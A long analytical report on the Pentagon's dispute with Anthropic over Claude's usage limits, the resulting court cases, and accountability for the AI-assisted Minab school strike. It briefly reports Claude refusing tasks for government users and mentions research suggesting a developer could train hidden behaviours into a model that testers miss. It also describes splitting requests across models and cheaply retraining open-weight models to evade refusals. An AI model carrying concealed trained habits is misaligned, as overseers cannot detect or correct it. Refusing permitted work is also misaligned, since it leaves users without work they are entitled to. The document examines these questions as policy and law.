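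An integrator can also make a model's refusals less effective without changing the model. It might have one model translate intercepted messages, a second summarise each person's contacts, and ordinary software rank the people. Each request looks harmless by itself, and none reveals that the result will be a list of suspects. An integrator can also swap one model for another. Maven used a version of xAI's Grok as well as Claude, so removing Claude alone would still have left it with a language model.

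Developers have the least control over models whose weights anyone can download. The military can run such a model on its own machines without telling the developer. It can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests, which researchers have repeatedly done at low cost. A licence may forbid certain uses, but the developer can't enforce it without finding out about a breach.

However, some of the control a developer loses may pass to the government. A government that holds the weights can let its testers and inspectors examine the model's internals, which they cannot do when an agency rents a closed model. It can also keep an exact copy of the version that proposed a particular target, which a later inquiry would need. Whether this happens depends on the government's overseers, who have considerable weaknesses.

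### The any-lawful-use clause

In a memorandum dated 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Such a clause lets the government use a model for any lawful purpose, with no further limits from the developer.

The Pentagon had been pressing Anthropic for these terms since the autumn, when the two sides began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. Anthropic had a two-year agreement with the military worth up to $200 million, and the company's terms already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. During the talks it agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions, but kept the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

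Anthropic defended these two limits on different grounds. Its argument about weapons was mainly an engineering judgement that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, it relied mostly on a view about what the law ought to be. It said that AI made things possible that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

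In February Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said the department wanted neither use. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes him as saying that it "has no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans", which he called illegal. If so, the restriction would have ruled out little that the Pentagon wanted to do. But whether mass surveillance is illegal depends on what the term covers. American agencies have bought location data from commercial brokers without warrants, and a model could combine millions of such records into a profile of each person. A government lawyer might call every step lawful while Anthropic called the result mass surveillance, and an any-lawful-use clause would settle that disagreement in the government's favour.

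Much of the detailed regulation of autonomous weapons is in Directive 3000.09, which the secretary can change. The clause would therefore permit more uses whenever the department relaxed its own policy, as long as no statute or treaty prohibited them.

Like Senator Slotkin's bans, Anthropic's two restrictions would not have stopped the use of Claude in software that proposes targets for an officer to approve.

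### From ultimatum to blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to the undisputed account of Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners. Or he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. The California judge later pointed out that these threats were hard to reconcile, because the second implied that the company was essential to national security.

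Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation on social media and went further, writing that no company that did business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even work unrelated to defence.

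Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, then set out the case against Anthropic in a four-page memo dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here."

The Pentagon relied on two laws that allow it to exclude risky suppliers of information technology. The first, Section 3252, dates from the defence authorisation act for 2011. Under the second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, legal challenges go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic therefore had to file two lawsuits, which it did on 9 March.

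### Two rulings under two statutes

Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech. Michael had written in his memo that the risk had grown as Anthropic began acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press", which gave her strong evidence. She also held that the government should have given the company notice and a chance to respond before acting. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity.

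Lin found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in Section 3252, which covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She read this as aimed at covert acts such as planting malicious code, not at a supplier that argues openly about contract terms. The statute also requires the secretary to tell congressional committees which less drastic measures he considered and why they would not work, which gives Congress a chance to question the decision. Hegseth had sent six identical letters that discussed no such measures.

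But Anthropic lost the Washington case. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing military purchases during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it and Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

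In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk under the 2018 act. It rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim because, in its view, the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. It rejected the due-process claim because the company had received prompt notice and a fair opportunity to contest the decision afterwards.

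Part of the difference probably lies in the wording of the statutes. The 2018 act covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. A supplier that trains its model to refuse some military tasks fits those words more easily. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Kevin Frazier (2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. CCIA, an industry association that had supported Anthropic in court, made a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), adding that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what might make them a supply-chain risk.

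But the courts also disagreed about the relevant facts. Lin saw retaliation for public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit majority saw a contract dispute. Lin accepted that Anthropic had no right to the Pentagon's business and that the department could choose its AI vendor. As long as it stands, the D.C. Circuit's ruling is enough to keep Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and out of contractors' work on them.

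### What each court made of the black box

Michael warned in his memo that the Pentagon would have to "operate a black box controlled by a hostile party". The phrase combines two claims, that nobody can see what is inside the model and that Anthropic could disable it or change its behaviour during an operation.

Lin rejected the claim about control because it was undisputed that Anthropic had no access to deployed models, and the government backed away from the claim. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, so opacity could not justify singling out one supplier. That left distrust, which the government based largely on Anthropic's public criticism. Lin also noted that the record did not explain why the Pentagon's tests before deployment would fail to find hidden faults.

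The D.C. Circuit's majority emphasised that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude" during training, and that these had stopped the model from performing tasks for government users more than once. This and the dispute over the overseas operation left the Pentagon "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended". The majority's reasoning did not depend on Anthropic having remote access to the model. The model's opacity helped the government's case, because a customer who cannot read a model's restrictions cannot be sure when they will apply.

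The judges had shown this disagreement at the hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Rao calling Claude "a fundamental black box" and Katsas calling it "still unpredictable". Henderson told the lawyers that she saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

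The two courts drew different conclusions from Claude's refusals. Lin discussed the refusal at the CDC and found nothing to suggest that the agency suspected malice or disliked how Anthropic had resolved it. That refusal also involved the commercial model, which had more restrictions than the version made for national security users. It is therefore modest evidence of how Claude Gov would behave in a war, but it shows that limits trained into a model can surprise a government customer.

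The majority's worry is technically sound. The experiment by Montoya and colleagues suggests that a developer could train a habit into a model and hide it from the Pentagon's testers, so the tests cannot rule out sabotage. But the same is true of models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, which all train their models to refuse some requests. Excluding Anthropic makes the Pentagon no better at detecting hidden habits in the models it keeps. More testers and access to the models' internals would reduce the danger from every supplier, but the Pentagon has cut its weapons testing office.

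The ruling also creates a problem for judicial control of the executive. If a model's unpredictability is a reason to defer to the secretary, he gains freedom because nobody, including him, understands the technology. A court could avoid this by asking what he did to reduce the uncertainty, such as testing the model on the tasks that worried him.

### The petition for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the petition makes four arguments:

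- The majority's reading of the 2018 act gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive.
- Hegseth skipped the advance notice that the act normally requires, with one sentence about urgency, and the majority wrongly excused this as a harmless error.
- Anthropic received less procedural protection than courts have given to groups accused of being foreign terrorist organisations.
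- The majority found no intent to retaliate despite Hegseth's public attacks on the company's "ideology".

Anthropic also complains in its petition that the government changed its case. Once it was clear that the company could not access deployed models, the Pentagon said its real concern was that Anthropic could modify each new version before delivery. This is Anthropic's account, but it matches what Lin described. The later argument is more plausible, because a developer exerts its technical influence through training. But the concern is less urgent, because the Pentagon decides when to install a new version and can keep the old one.

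The court had not decided on the petition by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

If the September ruling stands, it may also reduce what the public learns about military AI. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors could become more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. Much of what outsiders know about the any-lawful-use policy, and about how little a developer can see on a classified network, became public because one supplier argued in public and then sued. Contractors can set off what McCubbins and Schwartz call a fire alarm, alerting overseers to a problem, and few other outsiders know enough about military AI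 to do so.

### What other developers accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. By OpenAI's account, it agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes but kept three forms of control. The models would run only in the cloud, OpenAI would operate its own safety filters, and some of its security-cleared staff would stay involved. It said the contract ruled out using the models for domestic mass surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, largely by referring to existing laws and Pentagon policies. Amodei, whose company had just lost the Pentagon's business to OpenAI, dismissed the agreed safety layer as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff.

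Google reached its agreement in April. According to press reports, the contract states that the parties do not intend the models for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it reportedly gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions and requires the company to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

According to these reports, OpenAI kept more practical control than Google because it runs its own filters and can block a request, while Google must adjust its filters when the Pentagon asks. OpenAI may also have more technical control than Anthropic had with Claude Gov, although Anthropic's contract had stricter terms. How much more depends on whether OpenAI can see prompts on a classified network and what happens when its filters block something an officer wants. Senator Warren asked the Pentagon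 for the full contracts because the companies have not published them.

The Pentagon's May agreements for its classified networks included eight companies, among them OpenAI and Google. With that many suppliers, one company's refusal mostly affects which model the Pentagon uses. A company's limits can change what the military does only if its model is clearly better than the alternatives or its competitors insist on the same limits.

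### Who should set the limits?

Supporters of executive control point out that voters choose the president, the Senate confirms the secretary of defense, and both answer to Congress, whereas the public did not choose Amodei. They argue that a private company that could decide which lawful operations may use an important tool would hold a power nobody had delegated to it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, adds a practical argument, stressing the uncertainty that arises when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses" of technology on which missions depend. Thayer, who filed a brief for the government, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December that the Pentagon telephone them for permission to make an exception to one of the limits. If his account is accurate,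 a commander could hardly plan a mission that depended on such permission.

A company that declines to sell to the government is not vetoing the government's decisions. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to one of them. Elections give citizens control over a secret programme only if somebody can find out what officials are doing and hold them accountable. Executive lawyers often decide in private what counts as lawful, and courts seldom review the result. The executive has real democratic authority, but that authority is weakest in surveillance and targeting, the subjects of this dispute.

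The case for the company rests on its knowledge of the model, which it trained and has tested more than any customer could. Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposals came from Anthropic's "understanding of how these particular models behave", including where they fail. Similarly, an aircraft maker that states a maximum load gives the air force information it needs and is not accused of seizing command. If officials cannot understand a system, a warning from the people who built it is one of the few checks available before it causes harm.

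That argument supports the limit on autonomous weapons much better than the limit on surveillance, because knowing how a model fails does not give a company special insight into how much surveillance a free country should allow. Anthropic also has commercial interests on both sides. It wants government business, and it told the court that the blacklisting could cost it billions of dollars in 2026, but its reputation for caution is valuable too, and it campaigns for AI regulation. A company's limits may change with its finances, owners or competitors. People who like Anthropic's two restrictions might feel differently about a supplier that refused to let its model help enforce a law they supported. A company also cannot tell whether anyone is obeying its terms if it cannot see how the military uses its model.

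Most of these objections don't apply to limits set by a legislature. A statute binds every supplier and any later president who dislikes it. Legislators have to defend it in public, and voters can remove them. A law against a particular use would also give inspectors general and courts a standard to apply, whereas a private contract gives them very little. Some bills before Congress would enact versions of both of Anthropic's limits.

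Congress acts slowly and knows little about how the military uses these systems. A rule about today's models may be out of date within a year or two, and a majority may decide against having any rule. A supplier's refusal can bring a question to Congress's attention, as Anthropic's did, but it can't settle the question because another supplier may agree to the same request.

In the strongest arrangement, Congress would decide which uses are forbidden, and officials would choose among the permitted ones and answer for their choices. Developers could still decline the work, but those that took it would have to disclose the failures they know about. At present, such warnings can stay between the negotiators. Amodei's detailed email of 15 January about Claude's limits went to the Pentagon official who was trying to get them removed. Congress could require developers to send the same information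 to the defence committees and the Pentagon's testers. It could also require the secretary to explain in writing any decision to go ahead with a use that the developer considered unsafe.

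## Who can be held responsible when military AI contributes to civilian deaths?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, while children were in class. The strike killed more than 150 people, most of them pupils. American forces were using the Maven targeting software that day. The Pentagon investigated but had not published its findings by late November, so outsiders know much less about who made which mistake than about what happened to the school.

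### What is established

The building once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. According to Just Security, between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up separating the building from the base, the watchtowers came down, and the site gained three public entrances and a painted sports field. By February 2026, the building was recognizable as a school in public satellite images, and the school had had an online presence for years.

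Amnesty International found that guided weapons had hit the school directly, along with 12 other structures in the neighbouring compound. The attackers aimed at the building, but they may not have known it was a school.

The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, but it almost certainly fired the missile. The weapon was a Tomahawk, and only American forces fired Tomahawks in this war (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (CENTCOM), told a House committee in May that the attack "correlated" with an American strike. President Trump, who at first blamed Iran, said in June that "mistakes are made", according to Lotz (2026), *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*.

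Counts of the dead differ. Shalev cites the Minab prosecutor's figure of 156, including 120 schoolchildren and 26 teachers, and an independent count of 157, including 123 children. Iranian state media have said 168, according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). The two lower figures seem more reliable because they come with a breakdown of the victims.

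### What unnamed officials have described

Almost everything known about the cause comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may have wanted to protect themselves or their agencies. Their accounts agree that the error began with the Defense Intelligence Agency, which maintains the military's databases of foreign sites and still listed the building as part of the base. Just Security reports that CENTCOM officers produced coordinates from that entry without checking it against recent images. Sources for The Washington Post (2026) also said the cause was an intelligence error in the target list.

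Some people in the system had better information. The Decoder reports that the military missed an analyst's note identifying the site as a school. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that commanders had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* adds that, according to CNN, senior commanders did so for "expediency".

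Bloomberg's investigation in September gave the fullest account of Maven's part in the strike. As EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises it, people involved in the Pentagon's review said that Maven included the site among its recommended targets for the first day. Some CENTCOM personnel trusted its recommendations too much. The software had cut the time spent on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, an omission Bloomberg linked to staff cuts and decisions about the specialists' role.

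### Did the software matter?

In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they thought was an ordinary human one. Palantir, which built Maven, has said there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The headline of IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) contradicts these accounts, but the article's summary lists reliance on the system as one of several causes.

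These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A human agency kept the wrong label, Maven apparently repeated it, and people with little time accepted the result. Maven's accuracy at recognising objects in images may have played no part in the strike. It is not known whether the military would have struck the school without Maven. The database would still have contained the old label, but officers who spent hours compiling a target list might have looked at a recent satellite image. Maven's logs and the records of earlier target lists could help answer this, but both are secret.

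Even less is known about the language models. The New York Times reported that Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, but does not directly create targets. In June, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). The government has said that the war effort also used xAI's Grok, but no public evidence ties either model to this target.

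### The inquiry

The Pentagon gave the investigation to a general from outside CENTCOM, who sent findings to CENTCOM in April, the Jerusalem Post reports, but the Pentagon did not release them. A defence official explained that more study was needed because the failures went back years and involved several layers of mistakes. If so, that would also be a reason to publish what investigators had already established.

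CNN also reported conduct that is harder to excuse. Analysts normally review all the available intelligence after a notable strike, but by early July nobody had ordered that review. Sources said that CENTCOM had "locked down" the interviews with people involved, so that officers still planning strikes on Iran could not learn from them. One source connected the delay to 2025, when the Defense Intelligence Agency's director lost his job after the agency's assessment of earlier strikes on Iran contradicted Trump's claims.

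*Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported the demand from Congress for the findings on 13 July. Representative Jason Crow wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 13 October asking for a release date. Two days later, according to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The findings were still unpublished on 26 November, when *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reviewed the war. If Bloomberg's sources are right, officials kept voters from judging the strike on the government's own evidence when they voted.

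The US military has reported on civilian deaths more quickly in the past. In October 2015, an American aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The Pentagon published a long, redacted report less than seven months later.

### The UN mission's finding

The main public judgment so far comes from a fact-finding mission on Iran that the UN Human Rights Council created in 2022. Its report of September 2026 found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. It also found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. "Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt. The mission asked the United States for information but received no reply.

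*UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), an article for the campaigning site Antiwar.com, quotes the mission's conclusion that the failure went "beyond mere negligence" and that the United States had acted recklessly. The mission did not find that anyone had knowingly attacked children. A reckless attacker sees a risk and goes ahead anyway, whereas a negligent one fails to notice a risk that a careful attacker would see. The reported warnings about old intelligence matter a great deal because they suggest that somebody saw the risk.

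Some lawyers who are highly critical of the war still doubt the finding. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) rejects the mission's reasoning, though its author considers the war itself a crime of aggression. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case. One difficulty is that an indiscriminate attack usually means one not directed at a specific military target, whereas this missile apparently hit the building it was meant to hit. Another is that the 1977 treaty that makes such attacks a grave breach also requires the attacker to know that civilian losses will be excessive, and the United States has not ratified that treaty.

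Trumbull (2026) argues in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* that the law is poorly suited to giving the public quick answers after such attacks. The legal judgment depends largely on what commanders knew and could have checked at the time, and the military usually holds that evidence. Outsiders can establish that a building was a school much more easily than what an officer believed.

### Changes to targeting since the strike

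CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military has added more public information and stricter procedures for updating old targets before a strike. Maven still cannot correct the official databases, so a wrong entry may keep reappearing until someone at the responsible agency fixes it.

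If CENTCOM could add these checks within seven months, during a war, they were probably feasible earlier. That strengthens the case against whoever decided how the system would work, though it does not prove that an officer could have added the checks on the night before the strike. American civil courts do not let a claimant use such later fixes to prove negligence, partly to avoid discouraging them, but may admit them to show that a precaution was feasible if the defendant denies it.

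Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", not in whether a person or a machine decides. By that standard, the software changes are useful, but keeping the inquiry closed puts other schools at risk.

### Knowledge, control and the gap between them

People normally deserve blame for a harm only if they knew, or should have known, what they were doing, and had enough control to do otherwise. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that people who make or use machines that learn may meet neither condition. The manufacturer cannot predict everything the machine will do, and the operator cannot fully control it. If the machine causes harm, there may be nobody we can fairly blame.

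Robert Sparrow applied this to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned that the weapon would make its own choices, so blaming them seems unfair. The commander who sent it did not choose the target. Punishing the machine makes little sense, since it is hard to see how it could suffer. Sparrow thinks a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each death, so he concludes that using such weapons is wrong.

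Sparrow's argument depends on a machine that chooses targets itself, but Maven recommended targets to people who could refuse them. His argument also assumes that the relevant people behaved reasonably. According to the officials, an analyst had recorded that the Minab site was a school, and commanders had received warnings about old data. Either the people who had this information lacked the power to stop the strike, or those with the power ignored the information.

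That is closer to the problem of many hands, which Dennis Thompson named in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Thompson would examine what each official contributed. He rejected putting all the blame on the person at the top, who may have had little to do with the harm, and blaming the organisation as a whole, which lets every individual escape. He would accept ignorance as an excuse only if the official was not at fault for being ignorant. A commander who had turned down a briefing on outdated records, for example, could not use ignorance of the problem as an excuse.

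An opaque system can still make Thompson's approach harder to apply. Suppose that Maven ranked the school highly because of some pattern in a neural network, and the officer saw only the rank. Investigators could not fully reconstruct why the school ranked so high, but they could ask who decided to show officers a rank without the date of the underlying record. People are often responsible for a harm because of an earlier choice like this one. A drunk driver, for example, is to blame for deciding to drink and drive even if he could no longer steer when he hit someone. The same reasoning would apply to a commander who adopted a model without finding out how often it was wrong.

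### Blame on the nearest operator

Investigators may trace a failure to the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how people blame the human closest to an automated system for failures that person had little control over. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs a crash to protect the driver, Elish argues, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its makers.

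One of her cases is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The car's software failed to classify her correctly as she crossed the road with a bicycle, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving. Prosecutors decided the company was not criminally liable. They charged the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver was at fault, but so were the people who designed a job of watching a machine for hours in case it failed.

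The official statements about Minab could help lead to the same outcome. Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select targets and that humans decide. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Both statements are probably true, but they draw attention to an officer at a screen and away from the people who set the pace, cut the staff and maintained the database. There is no public evidence yet that the military has punished a junior officer for the strike.

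### The operator

Several people could count as the operator. One officer wrote the coordinates, another may have matched a weapon to the target, a third approved the attack, and a ship's crew launched a missile at a place they could not see.

For the war crime of attacking civilians, a prosecutor must generally prove that the accused meant to attack civilians or civilian buildings. An officer did not have that intent if he honestly believed a database entry that wrongly listed a civilian building as a military target. Some international courts, like the UN mission, have accepted recklessness as sufficient for certain war crimes, but the US military has taken the narrower view. After Kunduz, it disciplined 16 people and prosecuted none, reasoning that a war crime normally requires an intentional act and that the crew had thought they were attacking a different building.

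American military law also has lesser offences, including dereliction of duty, for which simple neglect can be enough. A court-martial would have to determine what the officer's duty was. If CENTCOM's procedures did not require a recent image of each target, an officer who approved the school as a target without one had followed the rules. If they did require one but allowed only a few minutes, the officer could barely have performed the duty. Either defence would lead investigators up the chain of command.

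### The commander

A commander can be guilty of a crime through his own orders if he acted with intent or, perhaps, recklessness. He may also be liable for crimes his subordinates commit. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a prosecutor must show that the commander had effective control over them, knew or had reason to know of their crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish those crimes.

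This doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate, so it does not fit the reported facts well. If each officer honestly believed that the school was a naval building, there may have been no crime for the commander to prevent. Software is not a subordinate, and a commander cannot punish it. The doctrine would be relevant if an officer had known about the school and attacked anyway, but nobody has credibly alleged that.

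The reported warnings make a stronger case for holding commanders responsible for their own conduct. A commander who learned that many target records were years out of date, but approved them unchecked to save time, knew of a serious risk to civilians. Whether that amounts to criminal recklessness depends on details that are still secret. A general warning about old data in the system is much weaker evidence than a warning about records in Minab. The people who decide whether to prosecute belong to the same military as the commanders, and some may have approved the plans.

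Commanders and planners have a separate duty to take feasible precautions, including doing what they can to verify that a target is military. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) and Amnesty both treat the use of outdated intelligence as a failure of this duty. The duty suits AI targeting better than the law of intent does, because a court can ask what checks were possible and whether anyone made them, without having to establish what anyone intended or how the software reached its result. In this case, checking public satellite images might have been enough. What is feasible depends on the time available. Breaching the duty is not automatically a crime, so even a clear violation may leave no individual to punish.

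### Senior officials

Defence Secretary Hegseth made decisions that may have increased the risk of such a mistake, though he did not choose the school. He announced an "AI-first" strategy in January. The Pentagon under him also cut back the civilian-protection work it had expanded in 2022 and 2023, and Bloomberg's sources linked the cuts to the absence of specialists at Minab.

A prosecutor could do little about an official's decision to employ too few specialists to catch an error. Choosing how many people to employ is not a crime, and showing that a particular specialist would have caught the error requires guesswork. Federal law also generally protects officials from personal civil liability for negligence in their work. Former presidents are even harder to prosecute, because the Supreme Court held in 2024 that they have at least presumptive immunity from prosecution for their official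 acts, and absolute immunity for some of them.

Political accountability requires the facts, but not proof of a crime. Congress can ask why the staff were cut and who accepted the risk. In a parliamentary system, a minister might resign over the answers, as the Dutch government did over childcare benefits. O'Connor reports that Trump and Vice-President JD Vance acknowledged that the war had probably contributed to their party's losses in the midterms. Voters had passed judgment on the war, but without the inquiry they could not tell what Hegseth or anyone else had contributed to the deaths at Minab.

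### Contractors and their immunity

Families might try to sue Palantir or a model's developer. They would have to show that the company was careless or its product defective, and that this contributed to the deaths. They would also have to overcome the legal protections that courts have created for military contractors.

In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the father of a Marine pilot sued the maker of a helicopter that had crashed into the sea. The pilot drowned because the escape hatch opened outwards against the water pressure. The Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

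An AI company could have trouble meeting the first and third conditions. The Pentagon can specify what a language model should do, but nobody can write a precise specification for billions of weights. A company that knew its system repeated outdated labels without flagging them, and did not warn the Pentagon, would fail the third condition, which requires warnings.

Other courts went much further than *Boyle*. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), relatives of people on the Iranian airliner that the USS *Vincennes* shot down sued the government and companies that had worked on the ship's air-defence system. A federal appeals court dismissed the case. It reasoned that the military owes no duty of care to people against whom it directs authorised force in combat, even by mistake, and that suing the companies would indirectly raise the same dispute. In *Saleh v. Titan* (2009), Iraqis whom contractors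 had allegedly abused at Abu Ghraib prison lost in the D.C. Circuit. The majority barred claims against contractors integrated into combat activities under military command, a description that would fit Palantir's work on Maven well.

The Supreme Court narrowed this protection in *Hencely v. Fluor* (2026). Winston Hencely, an American soldier, was badly wounded in 2016 when an Afghan employee of a Fluor subcontractor set off a suicide bomb at Bagram air base. The Army found that Fluor had not properly supervised the man. The Court let Hencely sue Fluor because the military had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct he complained of. The ruling weakens *Saleh* where a contractor departs from the military's instructions.

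Palantir's liability for Minab would therefore depend largely on its contract with the Pentagon. If the Pentagon told Palantir to rank targets using the official database, and it did, the company could say that it had followed orders. If Palantir had promised to display the age of each record and failed to do so, the families would have a better argument. But they would need to see a secret contract to learn which was true, and a court could still reject their claim by following *Koohi*'s reasoning that the military owes them no duty of care. An Iranian parent would also have a weaker case than a wounded American soldier, because a judge would have to examine the choice of a foreign target.

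### Does a developer without control bear responsibility?

Anthropic could not see prompts on a classified network or stop anyone from using a model it had delivered. A developer in that position can argue that it did not choose the target, did not know about it and could not have intervened. If blame requires knowledge and control, the developer does not seem to be to blame.

The argument that the developer had no control over how the military used its model is persuasive about the strike itself. It does not cover the months before, when the developer decided to sell to the military and accepted a contract that kept it from seeing how the model was used. The developer also knew more than the military about how the model fails. A drug manufacturer has no control over the patients who take its drug, but it still has to test the drug and print the side effects on the packet.

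A developer could run a fairly simple test of a language model for a targeting system on its own computers, without access to a classified network. The developer could prepare 200 fictional target files. In half of them, an old record would call the building a barracks while newer material, such as a school's web page, pointed to civilian use. The developer would count how often the model noticed the conflict. If the model missed 40 of the 100 conflicts, every officer using it ought to know that.

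A developer's responsibility depends on how it acted on what it knew. Anthropic's warnings to the Pentagon about Claude's limits count in its favour. But its public argument was mainly about weapons that act without human approval, and a person reportedly approved the Minab target. If the company never tested how its model handled outdated records, those warnings would not answer the criticism. The same question applies to xAI and every other developer that has since agreed to classified work.

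If no language model was involved in targeting at Minab, a developer is not responsible for the deaths there, however poor its testing was. It may still be responsible for exposing other people to risk. A developer's share of responsibility also does not reduce anyone else's. A commander who ignored a warning is just as much to blame even if a company failed to add a second one.

The developer is less exposed to legal liability than to ethical blame. To convict a company's staff of assisting a war crime, a prosecutor would normally have to prove at least that they knew their help would contribute to the crime and, under some statutes, that they intended it to. Selling a general-purpose model that someone later misuses falls well short of that standard. The developer's responsibility is therefore mostly to be able to tell an inquiry what it tested, what it found and whom it told. Amodei may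 honestly not know Claude's role, but a supplier cannot correct its product if it cannot find out whether the product contributed to a disaster.

### The state

International law offers the simplest way to assign responsibility. It holds a state responsible for what its armed forces do, even when an officer makes a mistake or exceeds orders. If the United States failed to take feasible precautions, it broke its obligations and owes reparation. A claim against the state does not require identifying the guilty officer or explaining the software, so it can succeed even when many people were involved or nobody understands how the system works.

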